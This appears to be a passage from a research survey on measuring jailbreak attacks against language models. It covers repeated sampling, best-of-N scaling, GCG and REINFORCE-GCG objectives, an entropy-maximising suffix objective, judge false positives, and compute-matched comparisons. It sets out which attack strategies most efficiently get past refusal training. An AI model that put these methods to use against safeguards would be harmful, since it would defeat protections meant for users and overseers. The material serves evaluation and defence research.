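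Models that almost always refuse under greedy decoding can still give harmful answers to plain requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without a jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
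| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B have the same attack success rate on greedy answers, but their rates differ by ten points after 10,000 samples. Part of the increase in measured success with sampling may come from judge errors, since each extra sample is another chance for the judge to call a harmless answer harmful.

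Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a smaller version of the test on Llama 2 7B with 50 AdvBench requests. With a single attempt per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, 50% succeeded according to a judge that followed a written rubric, and 100% according to phrase matching, which also counted incoherent and unrelated text as successes.

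A few samples are not enough to find rare failures. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, took one to five answers per request from small models and concluded that about three reveal most of the observable vulnerability. But even five samples would usually miss the rarest failures that Angell and colleagues found, and Luo and Gowda labelled the answers with simple rules.

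The number of samples also limits what an evaluator can conclude from finding no harmful answers. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposed reporting an upper confidence bound on the probability of a bad answer. When all $n$ samples are harmless, the bound is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. At 95% confidence, the bound is 95% after one sample, 5.8% after 50 and 0.3% after 1,000. A harmless greedy answer gives no bound, because it isn't a random draw. The method was developed mainly for unlearning, which means training a model to forget particular information. The paper found that sampling could recover most or all of the information that seemed to be gone under greedy decoding.

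Brute-force sampling takes a great many samples when harmful answers are very rare. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a copy of the model steered away from refusing, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy gives an answer with probability 0.01 and the original with probability 0.00001, that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. With this method, called importance sampling, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and each estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request, since ordinary paraphrases could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

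Another approach follows the most likely branches of an answer instead of sampling. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, kept at most two next tokens at each of eight steps, had a model judge the resulting openings, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. For four models with a greedy success rate of 0%, the total probability of harmful openings ranged from 0.002 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 0.211 (Mistral 7B). Across combinations of requests and jailbreak templates, this measure had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 with the share of harmful answers among 100 samples. However, eight tokens are barely longer than an affirmative opening, so the measure doesn't cover most of the answer, and neither does the target loss.

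### Adding samples to an existing attack

An attacker can use compute to improve a prompt or to sample more answers to it. Beyer and colleagues treat this as a problem of dividing a compute budget. They ran five attacks on the first 100 HarmBench requests, kept every intermediate prompt, and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. They counted an answer as harmful if StrongREJECT, a judge designed to produce few false positives, scored it above 0.5. The models were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and two models with extra defences: Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and a Llama 2 7B trained to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

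Sampling takes little compute compared with search. On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step uses as much compute as generating about 92 answers of 256 tokens, so 50 samples take little more than half a step's compute. Shifting compute from search to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal total compute, or matched the greedy baseline with up to 100 times less compute. Results were similar whether the attack sampled at the end, throughout the search or over the last few steps.

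The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. The table shows success rates in per cent on the two models without extra defences. In PAIR, one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to attack another. AutoDAN here refers to the genetic attack.

| Attack | Gemma 3 1B, 1 sample | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 sample | Gemma 3 1B, 50 samples | Llama 3.1 8B, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
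| GCG | 25 | 32 | 73 | 65 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37 | 37 | 84 | 68 |
| AutoDAN | 61 | 71 | 96 | 96 |
| BEAST | 9 | 21 | 27 | 52 |
| PAIR | 18 | 12 | 44 | 36 |

Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama with one sample but less safe with 50. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe harmful answers. If every request to Gemma had a 25% chance of success per sample, 50 samples would almost always be enough. The attack succeeded on only 73% of requests, which means that many had a chance of success near zero. Llama's risk was apparently concentrated on fewer requests.

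The evidence for the reversal is moderate. With 100 requests, gaps of 7 and 8 points could be due to chance, and the ranking does not reverse under any of the other attacks. However, the same reversal appears in a comparison with 250 GCG steps on each model, where Gemma's success rate was lower than Llama's with one sample (20% vs. 37%) but higher with 50 (87% vs. 79%).

### An objective that spreads the first token

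If an attacker can take many samples, the search doesn't need to make any particular answer likely. It can make the model's answers more varied and leave the judge to find a harmful one. Beyer and colleagues tested this with an objective that maximises the entropy of the first token of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}(s) = \sum_{v \in S} p(v \mid x, s)\, \log p(v \mid x, s)$$

The sum covers a set $S$ of allowed tokens, which excludes control tokens such as the one that ends the answer. Probabilities are rescaled to add up to one over $S$. The loss is lowest when all allowed tokens are equally likely. It requires no target text or judge during the search.

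Suppose a model has four possible first tokens. One begins a refusal and has probability 0.97, and the other three have probability 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.17. If a suffix changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy rises to 1.33. Greedy decoding still begins with the refusal token, but 60% of sampled answers begin with something else.

The next table compares the two objectives in GCG, again in per cent.

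| | Affirmative, 1 sample | Entropy, 1 sample | Affirmative, 50 samples | Entropy, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 5 steps | 11 | 11 | 44 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 250 steps | 20 | 6 | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5 steps | 22 | 23 | 46 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 250 steps | 37 | 29 | 79 | 84 |

After 250 steps, the entropy objective does worse than the affirmative target on both models with one sample. With 50 samples, it does slightly better on Llama and slightly worse on Gemma. The entropy objective's more convincing benefit is speed. After five steps with 50 samples, it leads by 12 points on Gemma and 18 on Llama. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with the entropy objective and switching to the affirmative target later.

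Without a suffix, sampling 50 answers per request succeeded on 46% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, the same as after five steps with the affirmative target. Those five steps therefore added nothing measurable, while five steps with the entropy objective added 18 points. Taking 1,000 samples without a suffix reached 65%, less than the 84% from 50 samples after a full entropy search. Raising the temperature isn't a substitute for the entropy objective, because it makes every token more random and the text soon becomes incoherent. The entropy objective directly changes only the first token. Extending it to later tokens did not help and sometimes made the answers incoherent.

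The entropy objective avoids overconstraint because it requires no particular wording, and the harmful answers it produced began more like the models' ordinary answers. It also can't inherit mistakes from a target. For example, one HarmBench target names a different task from its request, and the affirmative attack steered the model towards the wrong task. But the entropy objective is severely misspecified. A model could give every possible first token equal probability and still never give a harmful answer, so the attack depends on sampling answers to find out whether any are harmful.

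### Best-of-N attacks and how they scale

A best-of-N attack does no optimisation. It makes $N$ random variants of a request, for example by shuffling letters or changing capitals, samples an answer to each, and succeeds if any answer is harmful. An attacker can also take $M$ answers per variant. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, writes the success rate as

$$\text{ASR}(N, M) = \Big\langle 1 - \big[\langle (1-p_{b,a})^M \rangle_a\big]^N \Big\rangle_b$$

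where $p_{b,a}$ is the chance that an answer to variant $a$ of request $b$ is harmful, and angle brackets are averages over variants or requests. The inner average is the chance that one variant fails $M$ times in a row.

Trying a new variant of a request raises the chance of success more than sampling another answer to the same one. Suppose half of a request's variants have $p = 0.1$ and the other half can never succeed. Sampling one answer from each of 20 variants succeeds 64% of the time, while sampling 20 answers from a single variant succeeds 44% of the time, because that variant may be one that never works. But repeated answers can take less compute, since the model processes each prompt only once. If processing a new variant takes as much compute as generating an answer, Biroli calculates that the best choice for one small Qwen model is about four answers per variant.

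Evaluators want to predict the success rate for large $N$ from a small test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own unknown success probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$, the failure rate then falls as a power law, in proportion to $N^{-\nu}$ with $\nu$ fixed.

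Biroli argues that the exponent isn't fixed. His model is

$$p_{b,a} = \min\big(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\big)$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $\alpha_b$ is a barrier that belongs to the request, and $\eta_{b,a}$ is a random barrier that depends on the variant. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, the chance of harm is 5.0% at temperature 1 and 1.8% at temperature 0.5. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across requests and variants.

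The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred. Doubling the attempts cuts the failure rate by 7% when the exponent is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2. A model fitted on up to 100 variants predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 variants. On two Qwen models, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model.

Other researchers had reported that the failure rate eventually starts to fall exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the size of the dataset. Once nearly every request has succeeded, the hardest one determines the rest of the curve, and its failure rate falls exponentially. When he used more requests, the exponential fall began later. The end of such a curve may therefore reflect one request in the benchmark rather than the model.

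The model also provides a reason why rankings can reverse as the number of attempts grows. When barriers vary a lot between requests, some requests succeed quickly and others only after very many attempts. A language model with such varied barriers looks less robust after a few attempts, but more robust after many, than one with the same average barrier and less variation.

Most of these experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, but results from a test with altered characters fitted the same form. Biroli notes that the theory does not cover GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR, whose successive prompts aren't independent. An evaluator therefore can't use it to extrapolate the results of a suffix search.

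### Matching the quantity to the deployment

The right measure of success depends on who is making the attempts and how many they can make. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several risks that depend on a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. The table combines its measures with the three above.

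| Deployment question | Suitable quantity |
|---|---|
| What will a service that always decodes greedily answer? | Harm of the greedy answer |
| How many harmful answers will normal use produce? | Expected harm, averaged over realistic requests |
| Can one person succeed by retrying a prompt? | Worst of $n$, with $n$ set to the retries the service allows |
| Will any of many different prompts succeed, with one try each? | Aggregate risk, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$ |
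| How many prompts work reliably enough to share? | Share of prompts with $p_i$ above a threshold |

Even a tiny expected harm matters at scale. A service that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will give one harmful answer a day on average.

No test covers that many requests, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a smaller sample. They take the ten highest elicitation probabilities and fit a straight line to $-\log(-\log p)$ against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. For example, if the top prompt in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top prompt in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the line predicts about 0.002 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for the top prompt in 100,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

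Most of these forecasts use the probability of a fixed harmful text or keyword, which takes little compute but, like the affirmative target, misses harmful answers that are worded differently. Angell and colleagues avoid this by using importance sampling and judging whole answers. Both methods depend on future prompts resembling the tested ones, which they may not if an attacker adapts.

Comparisons between attacks also need equal numbers of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, one that rewrites requests and one that uses nested fictional scenarios. The rewriting attack was 32 points ahead when it could generate up to 25 answers and the other attack could generate only one. When both could generate five, the rewriting attack was 50 points behind, although this change also reduced the number of separate searches it ran.

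A very large $n$ creates a different problem. When Kapoor and colleagues took 100 samples for each of 18 jailbreak templates, three of their four models gave at least one harmful answer to every request. The success rate could not distinguish those three models, even though their chances of giving a harmful answer on a single attempt may have differed widely. Plotting success against the number of samples would show any early differences and where they disappear.

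## How much do errors of the judge distort comparisons between objectives?

Judge errors can raise an attack's measured success rate by as much as 30 percentage points, and they can reverse a ranking when one attack produces more answers that mislead the judge than another. Zhu and colleagues found the 30-point error by running three judges on the 800 GCG answers they had labelled by hand. The judges were HarmBench's classifier, a prompted Llama 3 70B from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and StrongREJECT's small fine-tuned model. On Gemma 2, a true success rate of about 10% was measured as nearly 40%. StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the three, but the comparison favoured it because Zhu and colleagues chose its cut-off of 0.6 to fit these same labels.

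### Errors that favour empty compliance

The judges mistook some incomplete and unfaithful answers for successes, but not direct refusals. About 85% of Gemma 2's answers were incomplete or unfaithful, so a judge that passed roughly a third of them would report a success rate of 40% instead of 10%. On Llama 2, only 24% of the hand-labelled answers were of this kind, so the same error rate would add about eight points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers had worked with answers from older models, which mostly either refused or gave harmful answers.

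A judge that counts some empty answers as harmful inflates the score of an objective that replaces refusals with empty compliance. Suppose two objectives each get 10 harmful answers from 100 requests. The first also gets 80 refusals and 10 empty answers, and the second gets 10 refusals and 80 empty answers. If the judge passes every harmful answer and a third of the empty ones, it will report success rates of 13% for the first and 37% for the second, although both produce the same number of harmful answers. Objectives that only suppress refusal are especially likely to have their scores inflated this way.

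The same error can make a real improvement look smaller. When GCG wrote the whole prompt for Llama 3, HarmBench's judge scored the usual target 14 points higher than Zhu and colleagues' stricter judge did, but scored the selected openings only 3 points higher. The improvement from using the selected openings was therefore threefold under HarmBench's judge and nearly sixfold under the stricter one.

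Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a successful attack. HarmBench accepts a clear attempt at the harmful task, which suits an evaluator testing whether refusal training withstood the attack. Zhu and colleagues require a complete, detailed and realistic answer, which is better for testing whether the attacker got anything useful. But HarmBench's judge also passed an answer that only restated the request, which should fail under either definition.

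### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed their judge to measure how useful an answer is to the attacker. A language model decides whether the answer refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

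Ratings of 4 and 2, for example, become 0.75 and 0.25 and give a score of 0.5. A refusal scores zero, and so does a non-refusal that gets the lowest rating for both qualities. Any capable language model can apply the rubric. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Gemma model on about 15,000 answers that the rubric had scored. Zhu and colleagues tested this fine-tuned version.

The formula gives low scores to some empty answers but not to others. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, an answer that only restated the request scored 0.13, while a joke that turned the request into gardening advice scored 0.93, presumably because it was full of specific detail.

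Souly and colleagues compared several judges' scores for 1,361 answers, from 17 jailbreaks and four models, with the median of five people's ratings. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human average, and error is the average absolute difference between the judge's score and the human rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column compares how the judge and the people ranked the jailbreaks.

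| Judge | Bias | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a rating prompt | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Phrase matching tended to rank the less effective jailbreaks highest. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but gives poor answers.

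HarmBench's judge did almost as well as StrongREJECT here, unlike on Gemma 2. The average errors are low partly because some cases were easy to judge. On answers that people rated above zero, the error was 0.24 for both HarmBench's judge and the fine-tuned StrongREJECT, and 0.20 for the rubric.

A newer comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), gives a similar ranking. It tested six judges on two human-labelled sets, using the same underlying language model for the five judges that need one. StrongREJECT's rubric agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second, and HarmBench's judge agreed slightly less often. The best judge, JADES, divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of the two sets, and counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed answers as successes.

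When successes are rare, a poor judge can still have high accuracy. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate on the second set, which contained no refusals, but more than a third of the answers it labeled successful were failures. Mu also counted partial successes as successes, so these figures don't measure how well the judges would do under Zhu and colleagues' stricter definition.

### When the same judge supplies the reward and the final score

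An attack that optimises a judge's score can raise it by eliciting more harmful answers or by eliciting harmless answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. If the same judge then measures success, the wrongly scored answers also count as successes. An attack with a fixed target may produce such answers too, but its search does not select for them.

The main REINFORCE-GCG results have this weakness. Geisler and colleagues report that the scores of 128-token answers during the attack almost perfectly matched the final scores of 512-token answers. But HarmBench's main judge gave both sets of scores, so the comparison only tests the effect of answer length.

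Their PGD experiments are more informative because the search used a smaller judge. The table shows REINFORCE's lead over the usual target in percentage points, calculated from their success rates.

| Model | Search judge, 128 tokens | Main judge, 128 tokens | Main judge, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 30 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41 | 23 | 30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | −7 | 12 |
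| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 18 | 9 | 16 |

With answers held at 128 tokens, changing the judge halves the average lead. Extending the answers to 512 tokens restores most of the loss, which suggests that the two judges disagreed largely about answers cut off too early to judge. If the search had mainly exploited errors of the smaller judge, longer answers should not have helped much. However, both judges come from HarmBench and may make some of the same errors.

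Beyer and colleagues ran REINFORCE-GCG with HarmBench's judge as the reward and scored the answers with an unrelated judge, StrongREJECT. With one answer per request, it beat ordinary GCG by 12 points on Gemma 3 1B and 5 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Geisler and colleagues had reported that REINFORCE-GCG led by 9 to 38 points. The change of judge can't account for the whole difference, since Beyer and colleagues also attacked different models, ran half as many steps and sampled the answers. They then reran the attack with StrongREJECT as the reward. The attack still mainly reduced refusals, so a mismatch between the two judges does not explain why compliant answers became no more harmful.

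Geisler and colleagues looked at randomly chosen successes and saw no systematic problem. But the excerpt they print from one, an answer to a request about illegal downloads, tells the reader to choose legal content.

### How sampling multiplies false positives

A small error rate becomes a large one when any of many answers can count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly passes 1% of unsuccessful answers. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 answers is

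$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 0.39$$

An evaluator would then report a success rate of 39% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. With one answer per request, the figure would be 1%.

In practice, a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misclassifies one answer to a request will probably misclassify similar answers too, which concentrates the false successes on fewer requests. The error rate also depends on the model being attacked. If 95% of a model's answers are refusals and the rest are useless, a judge that recognises every refusal but counts a fifth of the useless answers as successes has an overall error rate of 1%. An attack that replaces more refusals with useless answers raises that rate.

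*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls this "implicit judge hacking", as opposed to the explicit kind that can occur when an attack optimises the judge's score. Its main example is a best-of-N attack with up to 10,000 attempts per request. People labelled 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5, taken from this attack and four others. The paper counts only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. It prints the percentages the other way round, but the counts fit its report that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.

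Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, at separating the harmful answers from the rest. This was a hard test because one judge had already labeled every answer harmful, which excluded most ordinary refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges are close to chance on a typical set of answers. But the errors did affect comparisons. In one case, correcting for the judge's precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are right) moved the best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

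Beyer and colleagues checked their own sampling results in a similar way, by having two people grade 400 answers that StrongREJECT had counted as harmful. Its precision was 59% for greedy answers and 54% for borderline cases, where it had counted only one of a request's sampled answers as harmful. So false positives were common even without repeated sampling, and sampling lowered precision only slightly.

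Most requests counted as successful had several positive answers, which makes a false success less likely. If each positive verdict has a 54% chance of being right and the errors are independent, at least one of three is right 90% of the time. Correcting for the judge's errors in this way lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma 3 1B with 50 answers only from 73% to 70%. The true drop is probably larger, because similar answers tend to share errors.

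The corrected rates for single answers look too high as well. The correction lowered GCG's rate on Gemma from 25% to 20%, but multiplying 25% by the stated precision of 59% gives 15%. Beyer and colleagues also pooled all the attacks when they estimated precision, so their check can't show whether the judge is biased towards one objective.

### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

A judge that makes the same errors on every attack can shrink the differences between them but will usually preserve their order. The order can change when the error rates differ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate for one answer per request as

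$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and $f$ is the share of harmless answers it wrongly passes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ for the first system, and $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$ for the second.

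The same formula applies to two objectives on one model. Suppose the first has a true success rate of 40% and the second 30%, and the judge recognizes 90% of harmful answers from both. If it wrongly counts 5% of the first objective's failures and 25% of the second's as successes, the reported rates are 39% and 44.5%, and the weaker objective appears stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences: gibberish suffixes may cause a model to produce made-up answers that judges mistake for harmful ones.

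Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with three methods and found large reversals in the rankings. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first under phrase matching, with a success rate of 96.0%, but last, at 2.7%, under a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's rubric. They examined 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

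The ranking of two attacks that both aim for an affirmative opening also reversed when the judge changed. On Vicuna, StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier gave GCG 36% and the genetic AutoDAN 4%, while the Qwen3 judge gave them 34% and 64%. Without human labels, we can't tell which ranking is right. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated the Qwen3 judge, and earlier tests of StrongREJECT's accuracy used other models.

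### Checks for a fair comparison of objectives

The final judge should have played no part in the attack, whether as a reward, a way to choose target openings or a signal to stop searching. It should score the same saved answers for every objective. Zhu and colleagues also used a judge that compares pairs of answers, which needs no cut-off. They compared each attack's answers with those of an uncensored model, and their selected openings raised the attacks' share of wins from 10% to as much as 50%.

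People should then label a sample of answers from each objective on each model, ideally without knowing which objective produced them. The sample needs to include answers the judge rejected. Labelling only the positives, as Beyer and colleagues did, reveals false successes but not the harmful answers the judge missed. With estimates of both error rates, an evaluator can solve the formula above for the true rate:

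$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}$$

For Chouldechova and colleagues' two systems, this gives $(0.46 - 0.16)/0.60$ and $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.60$, both 50%. The estimates need many labels. With 100 labelled positives, the margin of error on a precision of 60% is about ±10 percentage points, which is too wide to separate two objectives with similar success rates.

A fair comparison also requires the same number of attempts for each objective. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation produced 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG produced one.

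The comparison should include the unmodified requests, with the same number of attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 plain requests from Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the requests counted as successes. Some of those requests were not clearly harmful, and text sampled at that temperature is often incoherent, so false positives may account for part of that figure too.

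## How much of an attack's gain comes from the objective rather than from search and compute?

Changing the objective can greatly strengthen an attack even when the search stays the same, but improving the search can help about as much. On Llama 3 8B, REINFORCE-GCG had a success rate 38 percentage points higher than ordinary GCG. On Llama 2 7B, *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gained 35 percentage points by replacing one long GCG run with several short ones, while still aiming for an affirmative target. The models and setups differ, so the two gains can be compared only roughly.

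### Proposing swaps and choosing among them

GCG uses the gradient of its objective to shortlist token swaps, then the exact loss to choose among 512 candidates. Geisler and colleagues varied these two steps separately on Llama 3 8B, with 50 HarmBench behaviours. They proposed swaps at random, with the gradient of the affirmative target loss, or with the REINFORCE gradient, and chose among the candidates with either the affirmative or the REINFORCE loss.

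Random proposals did worst whether the affirmative or the REINFORCE loss was used to select candidates, so the gradients do carry some information. But with REINFORCE selection, random proposals still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, and the affirmative gradient was unexpectedly good enough. The REINFORCE gradient gave some benefit even with affirmative selection.

The objective therefore seems to matter most when the attack uses it to choose among candidates. If only 1% of random swaps made a harmful answer more likely, a batch of 512 would still contain about five of them, so the attack could make progress without a good gradient as long as its loss ranked those swaps above the rest. Otherwise, it would usually discard them, however good the proposals were. Geisler and colleagues likewise suspect that the gradient of the affirmative objective suffices because GCG tries so many varied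 candidates. A search with fewer candidates would presumably depend more on its gradient.

Every run that used REINFORCE to compute the gradient or to select candidates also used it to pick the final suffix from all the steps. That final selection may explain some of the benefit of using the REINFORCE gradient with candidates selected by the affirmative loss.

### What each step costs

Choosing among candidates is also the slowest part of a step. The table gives Geisler and colleagues' timings for Llama 3 8B, in seconds per step on one high-end GPU.

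| | Ordinary GCG | REINFORCE-GCG, short harmless answers | REINFORCE-GCG, long harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | – | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Computing the gradient | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Judging answers | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Choosing among candidates | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| Total | 1.3 | 2.6 | 13.2 |

Going back to the affirmative gradient would save almost no time, because the gradient takes so little time to compute. REINFORCE-GCG saves more by scoring candidates on at most 40 tokens of each answer until the greedy answer shows signs of harm. It also leaves the random answer out of this scoring, which cuts the running time by almost a quarter.

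Beyer and colleagues counted floating-point operations instead of seconds. On Llama 3.1 8B, one REINFORCE-GCG step uses about as many operations as sampling 392 answers of 256 tokens, compared with 92 answers for an ordinary GCG step. The REINFORCE step therefore uses 4.3 times as many operations, whereas in Geisler and colleagues' timing experiment it took 9.4 times as long. The two comparisons used different models and answer lengths, but part of the gap is probably because generating text one token at a time uses a graphics processor inefficiently.

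Comparing attacks at 500 steps each hides this difference. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations share a dataset and a judge but keep each attack's original search settings, so the budgets don't match. It also argues that operation counts combine resources that have different practical limits, and that outsiders usually can't compute them exactly for a closed model. It instead compares attacks by the number of calls to the target model. This measure suits attacks on commercial services better than it suits GCG, which needs the model's weights.

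### Does the gain survive at equal compute?

On Llama 3 8B, most of the REINFORCE attacks' gain probably comes from the objective. Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps and plotted success against running time. A REINFORCE step takes 9.4 times as long as an ordinary GCG step, so 500 of them take about as long as 4,700 ordinary steps, close to the length of the full GCG run. The REINFORCE attacks succeeded more often at most running times on Llama 3. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the REINFORCE version of PGD did particularly well, even though each of its steps took 33 times as long as an ordinary PGD step.

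These curves may exaggerate REINFORCE's lead, because they measure success on answers of only 128 tokens, using the same judge that guided the REINFORCE attacks. When a different judge scored the PGD attacks on answers of that length, REINFORCE's average lead halved.

A better fixed target captures most of the gain with less compute. With AdvPrefix openings, ordinary GCG came within three points of REINFORCE-GCG on Llama 3. Finding the openings took about five minutes per request on two processors. At 1.3 seconds a step, 500 steps of GCG add 11 minutes, for a total of about 21 processor-minutes. The same number of REINFORCE steps takes between 22 and 110 minutes. (The estimate assumes that the AdvPrefix openings are about as long as the usual target.)

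The gain from the objective is less certain when the attacker can sample many answers. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG and REINFORCE-GCG for up to 250 steps each, which gave REINFORCE-GCG over four times as much compute. That extra compute would be enough to sample about 75,000 more answers per request. With 50 samples on Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE-GCG was only three points ahead of ordinary GCG. Sampling elicited harm more efficiently than further search with either attack, so that lead could easily disappear if ordinary GCG used the extra compute for sampling.

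Equal compute can also change how GCG compares with other kinds of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the average computation an attack needs to succeed on half of HarmBench's standard behaviours. On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG with the affirmative target needed about 400 trillion operations. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, needed 39 trillion, and random choices from eight handwritten or encoded templates needed 23 trillion. GCG ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates each, so the result is weak evidence about a full run. The experiment also didn't include GCG with another objective, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the affirmative target.

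### How harm scores change during a search

Suppose a share $n$ of answers are not refusals, and a share $q$ of those are harmful. The chance of a harmful answer is then $nq$. A search that raises $n$ from 0.3 to 0.8 while $q$ stays at 0.5 lifts the chance from 15% to 40%. If the affirmative target's main weakness is that it raises $n$ but not $q$, an objective that rewards harm should raise $q$.

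Beyer and colleagues' harm scores don't show this. The scores fell into three clusters: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. As GCG reduced refusals, $q$ stayed almost constant on every model except one of the four, a version of Llama 2 7B trained to refuse even after it has begun to comply. The results did not depend much on the exact thresholds.

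REINFORCE-GCG followed the same pattern, even when the same judge guided and scored the attack, and Beyer and colleagues do not explain why. Its advantage over GCG may come largely from removing more refusals, perhaps because its loss pushes the model away from its current refusals. If so, the gain would still be real, but the usual explanation for it would be wrong.

The choice of objective can affect $q$ in other experiments. AdvPrefix's openings tripled it on Llama 3. Beyer and colleagues found a modest difference between the affirmative target and their entropy objective, which only makes the first token more varied. By the end of the search on Llama 3.1, the entropy objective had produced relatively more answers scoring between 0.2 and 0.4, while the affirmative target had produced more high-scoring ones. So even the affirmative target seems to improve the quality of compliant answers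 somewhat.

Several explanations for the REINFORCE result are possible, but none has been tested. REINFORCE-GCG normally starts from the affirmative target as its seed, which may lead the model to similar openings. It also gives the most weight to early tokens, which largely determine whether the model refuses. HarmBench's judge rarely gives intermediate scores, so a poor compliant answer and a slightly better one tend to score about the same.

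The average could also hide an improvement. Suppose only easy requests get compliant answers early in a search, and 60% of those answers are harmful. Later, the share rises to 80% for the easy requests, but harder requests now produce just as many compliant answers, and only 40% of those are harmful. The overall share is still 60%. Tracking $q$ separately for each request would show whether this happens.

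Some attacks gain little from their search. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompt at each step with the first one and found that only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently found better prompts. An attack that tests an answer at every step can still succeed more often as it runs, because it gets more attempts. On Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN's handwritten starting prompts already worked so well that its search had little room to improve them.

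### Better search for a fixed text

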